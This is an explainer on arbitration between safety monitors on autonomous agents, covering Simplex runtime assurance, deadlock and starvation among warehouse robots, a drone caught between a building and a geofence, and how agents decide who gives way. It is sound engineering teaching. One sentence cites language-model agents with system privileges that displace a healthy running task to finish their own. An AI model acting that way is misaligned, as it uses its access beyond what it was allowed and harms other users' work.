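# Priority schemes for resolving conflicts between safety monitors on interacting AI agents

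## What safety monitors do and how they come into conflict

A safety monitor watches an agent (a robot, vehicle, aircraft or piece of software that acts on its own) and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule. Automatic emergency braking works similarly in a car, where the driver steers and accelerates as usual and the system takes over only when a collision is close. With one agent and one monitor, the monitor's command takes priority. Conflicts can arise when a designer adds a second monitor to the same agent or puts several monitored agents in the same space, because there may be no course of action that satisfies two monitors' rules at once.

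Arbitration is the rule that decides which of the monitors' incompatible demands the system meets. Designers usually base it on priority, a rank that each monitor or agent holds, either fixed in advance or changing as the system runs. The monitor or agent with the lower rank gives way. A ranking determines who goes first at a given moment, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone eventually gets to go, and some rankings bring a group of agents to a permanent halt even though each agent is safe.

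Few researchers have studied arbitration between monitors directly. Much of the theory comes from research on operating systems, where computing jobs compete for disks and files, and on coordinating robots. This theory applies to monitors only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

### A controller, a monitor and a backup

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the case to introduce runtime assurance, a term for designs in which a separate mechanism checks an unverified controller's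 commands and alters them when safety requires it.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. On every control cycle, a primary controller proposes a command. This controller may be a neural network, a human pilot or anything else that is capable but nobody can fully verify. The monitor works out what state the command would lead to. If that state lies inside a set engineers have established as safe, the decision logic passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise it switches to a backup controller, a much simpler component that only has to keep the system out of danger.

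In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is correct even if a person takes the place of the fast program. The Boeing 777's flight control software follows the same principle. Its normal controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller derives from control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions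 in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

In physical systems there is often no equivalent of checking that a list is in order. Sha's answer is to ask a weaker question: after this command, could the backup still recover? The answer depends on a distinction that Hobbs and colleagues draw between states in which the rule is unbroken and states from which it can stay unbroken. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, yet it is already lost. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall, closing at speed $v$ and able to brake with deceleration $a$, the safe states are those with

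$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

Engineers often cannot write a formula for the safe set of a more complicated machine. The monitor can instead simulate the backup action from the proposed next state and check that the machine ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest.

An agent that starts inside the safe set never leaves it under this scheme, whatever the primary controller proposes. Commands that would keep the agent inside pass. The backup command replaces any that would take it outside, and by the definition of the set, the backup command also keeps the agent inside. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Synergistic Simplex* for autonomous vehicles with machine-learned perception. Their proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the vehicle starts in a state that offers a safe backup action, that each backup action leads to another such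 state, and that the safety software operates within the limits for which its designers validated it.

The assumption about backup actions becomes less reliable when other agents are nearby. Full braking is a good backup action on an empty road, but not when a lorry is close behind. Whether an agent has a safe backup action may depend on what nearby agents and their monitors are about to do.

Monitors also interact differently depending on when they hand control back and how late they step in. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the agent switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. A latched monitor keeps control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Stepping in late helps avoid nuisance interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots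 flew toward the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers of Auto GCAS used the pilots' ratings to set a rule that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off. But a monitor that waits until the last moment leaves very little time to deal with a second monitor that fires at the same time.

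Some monitors act as safety filters instead of switching controllers. A safety filter changes a continuous command, such as a speed or a steering angle, as little as possible to keep it safe. It often uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast the agent may approach the edge of the safe set. Neither kind of monitor uses information about the agent's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as fundamental to Simplex that the safe controller does not have to provide what the advanced one provides. For example, a backup controller that stops a delivery robot has done its job even though the parcel has not been delivered.

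### Safety and progress

A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. Progress requires that every agent completes its task, either eventually or within a stated time. The "eventually" form is called liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) introduced the definitions of safety and liveness that computer scientists still use. It models a run of a concurrent program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences.

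A property $P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage. That is, if a run $\sigma$ is not in $P$, then some finite prefix $\sigma_i$ of it has no continuation in $P$. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence $\alpha$ can be repaired, meaning it has a continuation $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ is in $P$. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a complete specification for a group of agents always splits into these two parts, although one may be trivial.

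A warehouse might require that no two robots ever occupy the same spot and that every robot eventually delivers its load. If all the robots are switched on but never move, the first requirement always holds and the second fails. However, an observer could never point to a moment when the second failed, because the deliveries might still begin later. Monitors that check only for collisions would report no violations.

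Better monitors of the same type would not help. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of software agents that use tools, starts from Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor that watches a run and cuts it off before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Later work showed that monitors can enforce more if they can also hold actions back and reinsert them. But a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot guarantee that any agent reaches its destination. That guarantee has to come from the primary controllers or from the arbitration between them.

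The formal terms can mislead designers in one way. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is a definite bad event, and freedom from starvation as a liveness property, because the neglected party could always get its turn later. By the same test, "every robot delivers within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a missed deadline is an identifiable event that cannot be undone. A monitor can therefore detect a missed deadline, but detecting it does not get the robot there on time, and for a designer all three are progress requirements.

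In practice, engineers have put most of their effort into the safety half of the specification. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of robots that meet in doorways, corridors and other tight spaces, reports that the field often treats safety as a hard constraint and generally treats liveness as a soft one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in vehicle monitors. Earlier designs mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible, but do not establish whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints on its remaining budget. Anyone using a monitor that comes with a proof should probably assume that the proof covers only safety.

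### Three kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict occurs within a single agent, when two of its monitors require different actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one monitor that prevents collisions with the ground and another that keeps it inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. Both may activate at once when the aircraft is flying low near the edge of the permitted area. A design called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the two monitors separate and deals with the most critical violation first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the geofence to avoid the ground. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System instead merges protection against ground and midair collisions, so it considers only manoeuvres that avoid the other aircraft without hitting the ground. The merged design finds better manoeuvres but costs much more and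 takes much longer to develop. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2017) describe the general problem of several monitors acting on the same actuators, and propose identifying the conflicts first and then resolving them by priority.

Conflicts between agents are different because no single decision module controls both monitors. Each monitor controls its own agent and can only react to the other. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) warn that correcting paths on the fly may perpetually modify some agents' behaviour, so that they stay safe but never progress. Their paper, *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, is one of the few studies of ranked monitors on board separate agents.

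A safety rule can deadlock a group of robots even when it works as designed. The warehouse planner in *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) has a rule that stops any robot about to enter an occupied cell. If several robots form a ring, each about to move into the cell of the next, the rule stops all of them. Because the planner looks only one step ahead, it computes the same answer on every step, and the robots stay stuck indefinitely unless a separate check detects the ring.

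A third kind of conflict is over a shared resource that only one agent may use at a time, such as a lane, a block of airspace, or a lock on a file. The parties may never encounter each other directly. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe a milder version in telephone networks, where the contested capacity can be divided. One controller uses more capacity to raise throughput, while another withdraws capacity to save energy. Each decision is reasonable locally, but together they degrade the service. Belter and Głąbowski count resolving such conflicts among the field's open problems.

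Software agents can also resolve a conflict by force. *LeaseGuard* (2026) deals with language-model agents that hold system privileges and complete their own task by displacing a healthy task that was already running. This avoids waiting but harms the displaced task.

The differences between these kinds of conflict matter for design because a priority scheme ranks different things in each: the monitors of one agent, the agents themselves, or the requests for a resource. The kinds can overlap. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor, the conflict is both between agents and over a resource, the stretch of floor they both need.

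### Deadlock and its relatives

Deadlock is a state in which each member of a group waits for another member, so that none can move. In 1971 Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that hold in every deadlock between computing tasks:

1. Exclusive use: only one task at a time can use the resource.
2. Holding while waiting: a task keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
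3. No forced release: nothing takes a resource away from a task before the task has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: the tasks form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

They use traffic to illustrate how general the problem is. Four cars stand at the corners of a square, and each needs the space that the car ahead occupies. The spaces are the resources, and no car can release its own space until it gets the next one.

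The conditions carry over to monitored agents fairly directly, except that the monitor also enforces exclusive use. Two robots heading for the same narrow aisle may collide without monitors, but with monitors they stop and wait. Forcing the release of a resource is also harder on a warehouse floor than in a computer. As Coffman and colleagues note, an operating system can take a processor away from a task with little overhead by saving a few register contents and restoring them later, but the overhead may be much higher for a magnetic tape in use. Taking an aisle away from a loaded robot is more like taking away the tape.

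Engineers look for circular waits with a wait-for graph, which has an arrow from each waiting party to the one it waits for. If the first three conditions hold and each resource is one of a kind, a deadlock exists exactly when the graph contains a loop. Coffman and colleagues state this result for computing tasks, using an equivalent graph drawn between resources. When resources have interchangeable copies, every deadlock still involves a loop, but a loop does not prove a deadlock, because a party outside the loop may finish and free a copy.

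A deadlock can become unavoidable before any task has stopped. Coffman and colleagues show this with two tasks that both need the same two resources. Once each task holds one resource and still needs the other, every possible future ends in deadlock, even though both tasks are still running normally. They are like a car two feet from a wall that can no longer stop in time. A collision monitor checks for the wall ahead but has no similar test for the deadlock.

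Agents can also enter a livelock, in which they keep acting but none gets nearer to its goal, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. No agent is waiting for another, so the wait-for graph is empty and can't be used to detect the livelock.

Starvation occurs when one party is repeatedly passed over while others proceed. An arbitration rule can be free of deadlock and still starve a party, because freedom from deadlock requires only that some party proceeds.

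Priority inversion occurs when lower-priority tasks delay a high-priority one, possibly without limit. Some inversion is normal, because a high-priority task that needs a resource must wait for the current holder to finish. It becomes dangerous when a task of intermediate priority, which does not need the resource, keeps the holder from finishing. Operating systems commonly counter this with priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the holder the priority of the task it is delaying.

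### Red, Amber and Blue

These failures can occur with only three warehouse robots. Red has the highest priority, 3, followed by Amber with 2 and Blue with 1. They work in two storage aisles, X and Y, each one lane wide, and each robot's monitor blocks it from entering an aisle while another robot is inside. When an aisle empties and several robots have requested it, the one with the highest priority enters. Robots do not back out, so a robot whose job leads directly from one aisle into the other stays in the first until the second is free. This layout is realistic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) models a typical warehouse with one-lane storage aisles, some of them open to traffic in both directions.

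Red and Blue are deadlocked if Red is in aisle X and must enter Y while Blue is in Y and must enter X. Both monitors block the move, and the wait-for graph has one arrow from Red to Blue and another back. Red's higher priority makes no difference, because the ranking only determines which robot gets an empty aisle, and both aisles are occupied.

**Priority inversion.** Suppose robot Red outranks Amber, and Amber outranks Blue. Blue is in aisle X and can leave only through aisle Y, Red is waiting outside to enter X, and Amber has a long series of short jobs in Y. Each time Amber leaves Y, it immediately asks to enter again and outranks Blue, so Blue stays in X and Red stays outside. Red, the highest-ranked robot in the building, has to wait until Amber runs out of jobs, even though the two never ask for the same aisle.

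**Starvation** occurs when all three robots need X and the jobs of Red and Amber overlap, so that whenever one of them drives out, the other is already waiting at the entrance. Blue is waiting there too but loses every time, so it never gets in. This happens even though the aisle is in constant use, the wait-for graph never contains a loop, and every decision follows the ranking.

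## Ranking the monitors inside one agent

A single decision module can resolve conflicts between two monitors on one agent. The designer can also search for conflicts before the agent runs. This search should come before the ranking, because changing a threshold or a backup action eliminates some conflicts, and the ranking then only has to resolve the rest.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

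Let $U_i(x)$ be the set of actions that monitor $i$ permits when the agent is in state $x$. The state may include position, speed and heading, and an action may be a new heading or a braking command. Two monitors conflict in state $x$ if their sets have no action in common:

$$U_1(x) \cap U_2(x) = \varnothing.$$

If the sets overlap, any action in the overlap satisfies both monitors and their rank does not matter.

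With three or more monitors, checking them in pairs is not enough, because every pair can have a permitted action in common even when no action satisfies all the monitors. For example, one monitor might permit turning left or going straight, another going straight or turning right, and a third turning left or right. Checking pairs is enough if the action is a single number, such as a turn rate, and each monitor permits an unbroken range of values.

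Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have defined these sets for monitors that share an actuator. They call these monitors enforcers. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niz, Andersson and Moreno call an enforcer's safe set its enforceable states, $C$. The enforcer permits only actions that keep the agent in $C$. In their example, a drone flies at constant speed inside a rectangular fence, and each command is a heading. Near one side of the fence, the enforcer permits only headings that point away from that side.

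Once the designer has written these sets as logical formulas, a solver can search for conflicts. A solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a group of formulas or proves that there are none. Andersson, de Niz and Moreno (2019), in *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, write the monitors in linear arithmetic and give the formulas to a solver called Z3. They run it in flight, when the sensors have already supplied the state and the solver only has to find an action. A designer can run the same formulas in advance by leaving the state open as well:

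$$\exists x \in C_1 \cap C_2 \ \text{ such that no action } a \text{ is in } U_1(x) \cap U_2(x).$$

If the solver finds such a state, the designer can examine that specific conflict. If it proves that none exists, the two monitors never conflict within the model. The proof does not cover gusts or sensor errors that the model leaves out.

This test is incomplete because two monitors can agree on an action that leads straight to a conflict. The designer needs the states from which the agent can keep obeying both rules, and these are often fewer than the overlap of $C_1$ and $C_2$ suggests. For example, a car approaching a wall with a lorry close behind may be able to brake hard enough to avoid the wall or gently enough to avoid being hit by the lorry, but not both.

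Nested thresholds can remove some conflicts. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses an aircraft with three layers of protection: a human safety pilot, a monitor of flight limits such as angle of attack and velocity, and a monitor for collisions and the geofence. The collision and geofence monitor has to work within the safety thresholds of the other two layers. If its avoidance manoeuvres stay inside the flight limits, they never set off the flight-limit monitor, but these gentler manoeuvres have to start earlier.

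*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) proves, for software agents, that a group of finite-state monitors enforces all of its rules together if no two of them observe the same events. When monitors share events, the computation needed to check the combination can grow exponentially. Two monitors on one steering actuator both check the same command, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

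No search will find every conflict. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) expect deployed AI systems to face situations in which no available course of action fully satisfies all their constraints. The arbitration rule then determines which constraint to relax.

### A drone between a building and a boundary

A small fixed-wing drone flies north at 10 metres per second, 1.8 metres inside a boundary on its left. A long building nine metres ahead straddles the boundary. The building's left face is 2.2 metres outside the boundary, and its right side extends too far for the drone to go round. The drone cannot stop or climb in time. It chooses a heading once a second, in steps of 5° up to 45° either way, and turns to it instantly.

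The obstacle monitor requires one metre of clearance from the building, so the drone must move at least $1.8 + 2.2 + 1 = 5$ metres to the left. A turn of angle $\theta$ moves it $10 \sin\theta$ metres sideways in one second, so the obstacle monitor permits only left turns of 30° to 45°. The boundary monitor lets the drone move no more than 1.8 metres to the left, so it permits left turns of up to 10°, straight flight and any right turn. No heading satisfies both monitors, although each can be satisfied on its own.

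| Arbitration rule | Heading | Furthest outside the boundary | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, obstacle monitor first | 45° left | 5.3 m | Avoided |
| Strict priority, boundary monitor first | Straight | Stays inside | Hit |
| Any veto wins | None permitted; straight by default | Stays inside | Hit |
| Lowest-ranked rule relaxed first, obstacle rule on top | 30° left | 3.2 m | Avoided |
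| Weighted compromise, equal weights | 20° left | 1.5 m | Hit |

The strict-priority rows assume that the obstacle monitor's preset manoeuvre is the hardest left turn and that the boundary monitor's is to fly parallel to the boundary.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the highest-ranked monitor with an active alarm controls the agent, and the others have no influence. The top monitor's rule holds as long as the agent starts in an enforceable state and the monitor acts in time. The top monitor must also check the commands of lower-ranked monitors, because a boundary monitor that takes control can steer a drone into a building as easily as a faulty primary controller can. The agent may break lower-ranked rules by more than necessary. In the example, the drone goes 5.3 metres outside the boundary when 3.2 would have been enough.

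In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) used this kind of ranking on two simulated delivery robots. Each robot had monitors for collisions, a geofence and battery charge, ranked in that order. The collision monitor made one robot wait, the geofence monitor made the robot skip to its next destination, and the battery monitor sent it to the charger. These responses are incompatible, so the decision module needed a ranking, which the programmers wrote by hand. The order is sensible, but a fixed ranking does not account for a lower-ranked hazard that gets worse while the agent deals with a higher one. For example, a robot with a low battery will keep draining it while waiting for another robot.

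NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) ranks monitors by the consequences of the violations they are meant to prevent. Each monitor requests a manoeuvre and reports its consequence level, and a central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor reporting the most serious consequence. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, human safety comes first, then preventing damage to property, then the mission. EVAA may therefore sacrifice an unpiloted aircraft to avoid hitting a piloted one.

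The same two monitors can need opposite rankings on different aircraft. Skoog's slides in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* class a midair collision as loss of life and a ground collision as loss of property. That makes sense for a drone with nobody on board, but in a piloted aircraft a ground collision can also kill. A designer who reuses monitors on another vehicle has to rank them again.

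Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, argue for separate monitors because several simple systems are more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. Hobbs and colleagues note that this makes the decision module harder to verify. NASA began flight tests in May 2017 without integrating the monitors, so that engineers could see how they interacted. One scenario combined waypoint following with a geofence, a no-fly zone, ground collision avoidance and a 600-foot obstacle. The project later moved to simulators because of the pandemic, and *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that EVAA could resolve priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards. These demonstrations cover only the scenarios the engineers chose, so they are much weaker evidence than a proof about all states.

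Strict priority can also make an agent switch back and forth between two monitors' commands. Suppose the drone has rounded the corner and is flying alongside the building, still outside the boundary. The building is 50 metres long, and the drone now chooses a heading ten times a second. When the obstacle monitor is inactive, the boundary monitor turns the drone 30° right, towards the permitted area and therefore towards the building. At one metre from the wall, the obstacle monitor takes over and turns it 30° left. If the obstacle monitor releases control as soon as the clearance exceeds one metre, control can switch between the two monitors at almost every decision.

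A latch slows the switching. If the obstacle monitor keeps control until the clearance reaches 3 metres, the drone has to move 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second, which takes 0.4 seconds in each direction. The drone passes the building in just under six seconds, and control switches about 14 times. It is outside the boundary that whole time, so the boundary monitor's turns in control never bring it back inside. The switching ends only if the boundary monitor is limited to headings that the obstacle monitor permits, and the drone then flies straight along the wall.

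A ranking that changes with urgency can cause the same problem even without a wall. While the agent deals with the most urgent hazard, another may become more urgent, and then the first may return to the top. Belter and Głąbowski's proposed criteria for settling conflicts between network controllers include urgency, the importance of the service, policy precedence, the severity of the impact and whether the action is reversible. Urgency and severity can change from one second to the next, so a designer who uses them should also set a minimum time before control can pass to another monitor.

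### Any veto wins

Access-control languages such as XACML, which organisations use to write rules about who may open which files, offer a rule called deny-overrides, under which one refusal outweighs any number of approvals. If an agent applies this rule to its monitors, it never takes an action that any of them forbids. Every monitor, including the top one, has the same veto, so in effect there is no ranking.

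Deny-overrides works well for files because a refusal leaves the file as it was. A drone in flight keeps moving even if the monitors refuse every action. In the example, the monitors together veto all 19 headings, and the default of flying straight takes the drone into the building. The rule is safe only if every state the agent can reach has a fallback that all the monitors permit. For a quadcopter, that fallback may be hovering, but only if it still has room to stop.

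Even with a fallback, deny-overrides can keep the agent from making progress. One overcautious monitor can leave the agent hovering until its battery runs out, and no other monitor can overrule it.

Software agents can usually do nothing for a moment, so the rule suits them better. But *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies a problem when several controls evaluate an action and one of them can also change it. If one control approves an email and a second then replaces the attachment, the first approval no longer applies to the email the agent will send. Every control can evaluate the changed action again, but the agent enters a livelock if two controls keep undoing each other's changes.

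Safety filters in a chain have a similar problem. Each filter adjusts the command from the previous one, and no other filter checks the last filter's output. The last filter therefore has the highest priority, whether or not the designer intended it.

### Relaxing the lowest-ranked rule first

The Carnegie Mellon procedure tries to satisfy every monitor before it gives up on any of them:

1. If all the monitors permit the primary controller's command, the agent carries it out.
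2. If they do not, but their permitted sets overlap, the agent takes an action from the overlap.
3. If the sets do not overlap, the procedure drops the lowest-ranked monitor and starts again with the rest.

For two monitors, de Niz (2017), in *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance*, gives a short formula for the combined permitted set:

$$U_{1,2} = \begin{cases} U_1 \cap U_2 & \text{if this is not empty,} \\ U_1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

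If the agent starts in $C_1$, the top monitor keeps the guarantee it would have on its own, because every action the procedure can choose is in $U_1$. This argument does not rely on the theory of computing jobs, but it assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly and that each command arrives on time.

Andersson and colleagues tested both rankings on two Parrot mini-drones, which people flew with Xbox controllers while eight cameras tracked their positions. A fence monitor kept each drone inside a marked area, and a separation monitor kept the drones apart. When one drone approached the other, the separation monitor pushed the second drone away until it reached the fence. With the fence ranked first, the second drone stopped at the fence and the first came too close. With separation ranked first, the second drone kept its distance but went through the fence.

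The timing assumption caused more trouble. De Niz and colleagues sped up Z3 by storing earlier results, but never obtained a guaranteed upper limit on its running time. They added a component that makes the drone hover if no answer has arrived by the deadline. This component doesn't use the ranking, so the designer has to check separately that hovering meets the top monitor's safety requirement.

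The procedure can also drop more monitors than necessary. Suppose the first and second monitors conflict, while the third is compatible with the first. The procedure drops the third monitor, finds that the conflict remains, and then drops the second, so the agent loses the third monitor's protection for no benefit. A better method goes down the ranking and keeps each monitor that is compatible with those already kept.

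A more serious problem arises after an agent has broken a lower-ranked rule. The procedure uses a lower monitor only while the agent is in that monitor's enforceable set. Once a drone has crossed a fence that ranks below separation, the procedure applies only the separation monitor. If the pilot then steers further outside the fence, the procedure allows the command because it has no step for bringing the drone back.

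Measuring how badly an action breaks each rule solves this. In the example, the obstacle monitor permits left turns of 30°, 35°, 40° and 45°, and the 30° turn takes the drone the shortest distance outside the boundary. Rulebooks, a framework that SpaceWar describes, generalise the idea. Some rules may share a rank, and others may have no defined order. The robot works out which rules it can still satisfy and chooses the action that does best under the highest-ranked of these. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for robots that work alongside people, also limits how much it interferes. It assesses the risk by priority, looks up which actions its policy permits at that risk, and takes the least restrictive one. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a language for both writing programs and proving things about them. Such proofs can show that the program follows the policy, but people still have to decide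 whether the policy ranks the risks correctly.

When rules are graded, the top-ranked one needs a threshold at which it counts as satisfied. If the obstacle rule rewarded every extra centimetre of clearance, the drone would always turn 45°, however far outside the boundary that took it. If the rule requires only one metre, the lower-ranked rules can still affect which turn the drone takes.

Research on feature interactions, in which separately developed components of a car or drone affect each other in unexpected ways, has taken a similar direction. Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues observe in *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions* that existing methods rely on priority lists or fixed strategies. Chu, Shedden and colleagues instead weaken the requirements while the system runs, in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*. For the drone,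 this could mean temporarily replacing "stay inside the boundary" with "go no more than 3.2 metres outside it", so that the boundary monitor still has a rule to enforce during the conflict.

### Weighted compromise

A weighted compromise gives each monitor a penalty that grows as the action departs from its demand, and chooses the action with the lowest total. For left turns of $\theta$ degrees between 10 and 30, a common form is

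$$w_1(30-\theta)^2 + w_2(\theta-10)^2,$$

where $w_1$ is the weight of the obstacle monitor and $w_2$ that of the boundary monitor. With equal weights the best turn is 20°. The drone leaves the permitted area and hits the building anyway, which breaks both rules when it could have kept either one. If the obstacle monitor has three times the weight, the turn is 25° and the drone passes about 0.2 metres from the building, still too close.

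The drone makes the required 30° turn only if the obstacle monitor has more than seven times the boundary monitor's weight. That threshold changes with the situation. If the drone had to stay 3.5 metres inside the boundary, the boundary monitor would require a right turn of at least 10°, and the ratio would have to exceed 15. So a designer cannot assume that weights chosen from a few test cases will enforce a ranking in other situations.

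Penalties proportional to the departure are less sensitive to the choice of weights. With two monitors, any weight ratio above one gives the 30° turn. But the weights of lower monitors add up, so three monitors with a weight of 0.4 each can together outweigh a top monitor with a weight of 1.

For these reasons, a weighted compromise is a poor way to choose between safety rules, since in general it doesn't guarantee that the top monitor's rule will be followed. It is more useful for choosing between actions that are already acceptable. In De Niz's scheme, the decision module adds up the monitors' scores only for actions that all of them permit or, in a conflict, for those that the top monitor permits, so the top monitor's guarantee still holds.

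### Merging the monitors

The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which merges the ground and midair systems for fighter aircraft, offers an alternative to ranking separate monitors. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the F-16's ground system has a single manoeuvre, which ends in a 5g pull, while the air system chooses from nine. Ruling out any of the nine that would fly the aircraft into the ground amounts to intersecting the permitted sets. The list is short enough for engineers to verify every manoeuvre in advance.

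Guy Norris of Aviation Week flew on a test of the system in 2017 and described it in *Inside View*. In the hardest test, two F-16s flew head-on through a gap between two mountains, below 5,000 feet. For safety they were 1,200 feet apart in altitude, but the software treated them as level. Both aircraft banked right into a climbing 5g turn, and Norris's passed between the peak and the other F-16. The test pilot, Jameel Janjua, said the aim was to force the system to choose between avoiding the other aircraft and avoiding the ground, and that its "smart decision" was to avoid both. In an earlier crossing test at high altitude, the system activated but neither aircraft manoeuvred, because both had already entered the exclusion zones.

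The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that one technical gap was keeping Auto ICAS out of service and that more development and flight tests were needed. A combined system also needs a ranking for cases where no manoeuvre on its list avoids both hazards.

Safety filters can combine rules without a list of manoeuvres. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put limits on g-force, altitude and position into one filter on a modified F-16. Each limit has a function $h_i(x)$ that is positive while the aircraft is within it. The designer can combine them into $h(x) = \min_i h_i(x)$, which is positive only if the aircraft is within all of them. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next $T$ seconds and computes

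$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the state that the aircraft would reach after $t$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and $h_b$ is non-negative in a set of states where that manoeuvre can keep it safe indefinitely. If $h_I(x) \ge 0$, this one manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within every limit. As the aircraft nears the edge of this region, the filter gradually mixes the backup command into the pilot's. This avoids the problem with compromises between monitors, because the single backup respects all the limits. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

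No rule gives way to another inside this region, but the pilot has less room to fly. For the drone near the building, the filter would have had to intervene well before the nine-metre mark, while there was still space to turn back. Adding a rule also changes the region, so engineers must recheck the combined design, whereas EVAA's separate monitors are easier to add and verify individually. If a gust or a late detection puts the agent outside the region, the minimum treats all the rules alike, so the designer must still decide which one should give way.

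## Deciding which agent gives way

Without a shared decision module, each of two agents that meet must apply the ranking itself, using its own sensors and the messages it has received. If both conclude that they have priority, they may collide or their monitors may stop them both, and if both conclude that they must give way, neither moves.

### Five bases for a ranking

Designers can rank agents by a fixed identity number, position, order of arrival, urgency or a bid. A usable ranking has no ties, and every agent arrives at the same one. It also has no loops, such as A giving way to B, B to C and C to A, and agents can't gain from making false claims.

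| Basis | Ties | Same answer on every agent | Loops | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity number | None if every number is unique | Yes, once the agents have exchanged numbers | None | Difficult if an outside body issues the numbers |
| Position | Possible, for example head-on | Only if the agents' sensors agree | Possible | Difficult if other agents can see for themselves |
| Order of arrival | Possible if two agents arrive almost together | Only with a shared record of arrival times | None with a shared record | Easy if agents report their own times |
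| Urgency | Common | Only if all agents use the same scores | None with shared scores | Easy, and the liar goes first |
| Bid | Possible | Only if all agents see the same bids | None with shared bids | Payment can make them unprofitable |

Every basis except position gives each agent a single number, which is enough to prevent loops. Suppose agent $i$ has a score $s_i$, such as its urgency, and a unique identity number $n_i$ that settles ties. Agent $i$ gives way to agent $j$ if

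$$s_j > s_i \quad \text{or} \quad (s_j = s_i \ \text{and} \ n_j < n_i).$$

In any chain where each agent gives way to the next, the score never falls from one agent to the next, and when two consecutive agents have the same score, the second has the lower identity number. The chain therefore cannot return to its first agent. This holds for any kind of agent, with or without a monitor, but it assumes that all agents compare the same scores.

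That assumption can fail even with good sensors. Suppose robot A reaches a doorway at 10.0 seconds and robot B at 10.1. Each registers its own arrival at once and the other's 0.2 seconds late. A records B's arrival at 10.3, B records A's at 10.2, and each concludes that it was first. If they send each other their own recorded times, both compare 10.0 with 10.1 and agree that A goes first. Even if one clock were wrong, they would still compare the same two numbers and agree on an order. That order might be unfair, but agreement matters more for avoiding a collision.

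Urgency is harder to share because it keeps changing. An agent may act on an urgency score that has gone out of date since the other agent sent it, and two agents that keep recalculating can swap ranks halfway through a manoeuvre. One remedy is to freeze the scores until the conflict is over.

Fixed identity numbers avoid these problems, but they are unrelated to need, and the agent with the lowest-priority number always gives way unless the priorities rotate.

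### Four cars at a crossing

In many countries, a driver at an unmarked crossing gives way to cars coming from the right. Suppose four cars arrive together, one from each direction, all going straight on. The car from the south has the car from the east on its right, so it waits. The car from the east waits for the car from the north, which waits for the car from the west, which waits for the car from the south. Every driver is obeying the rule, but the wait-for graph is a loop of four arrows, so nobody moves.

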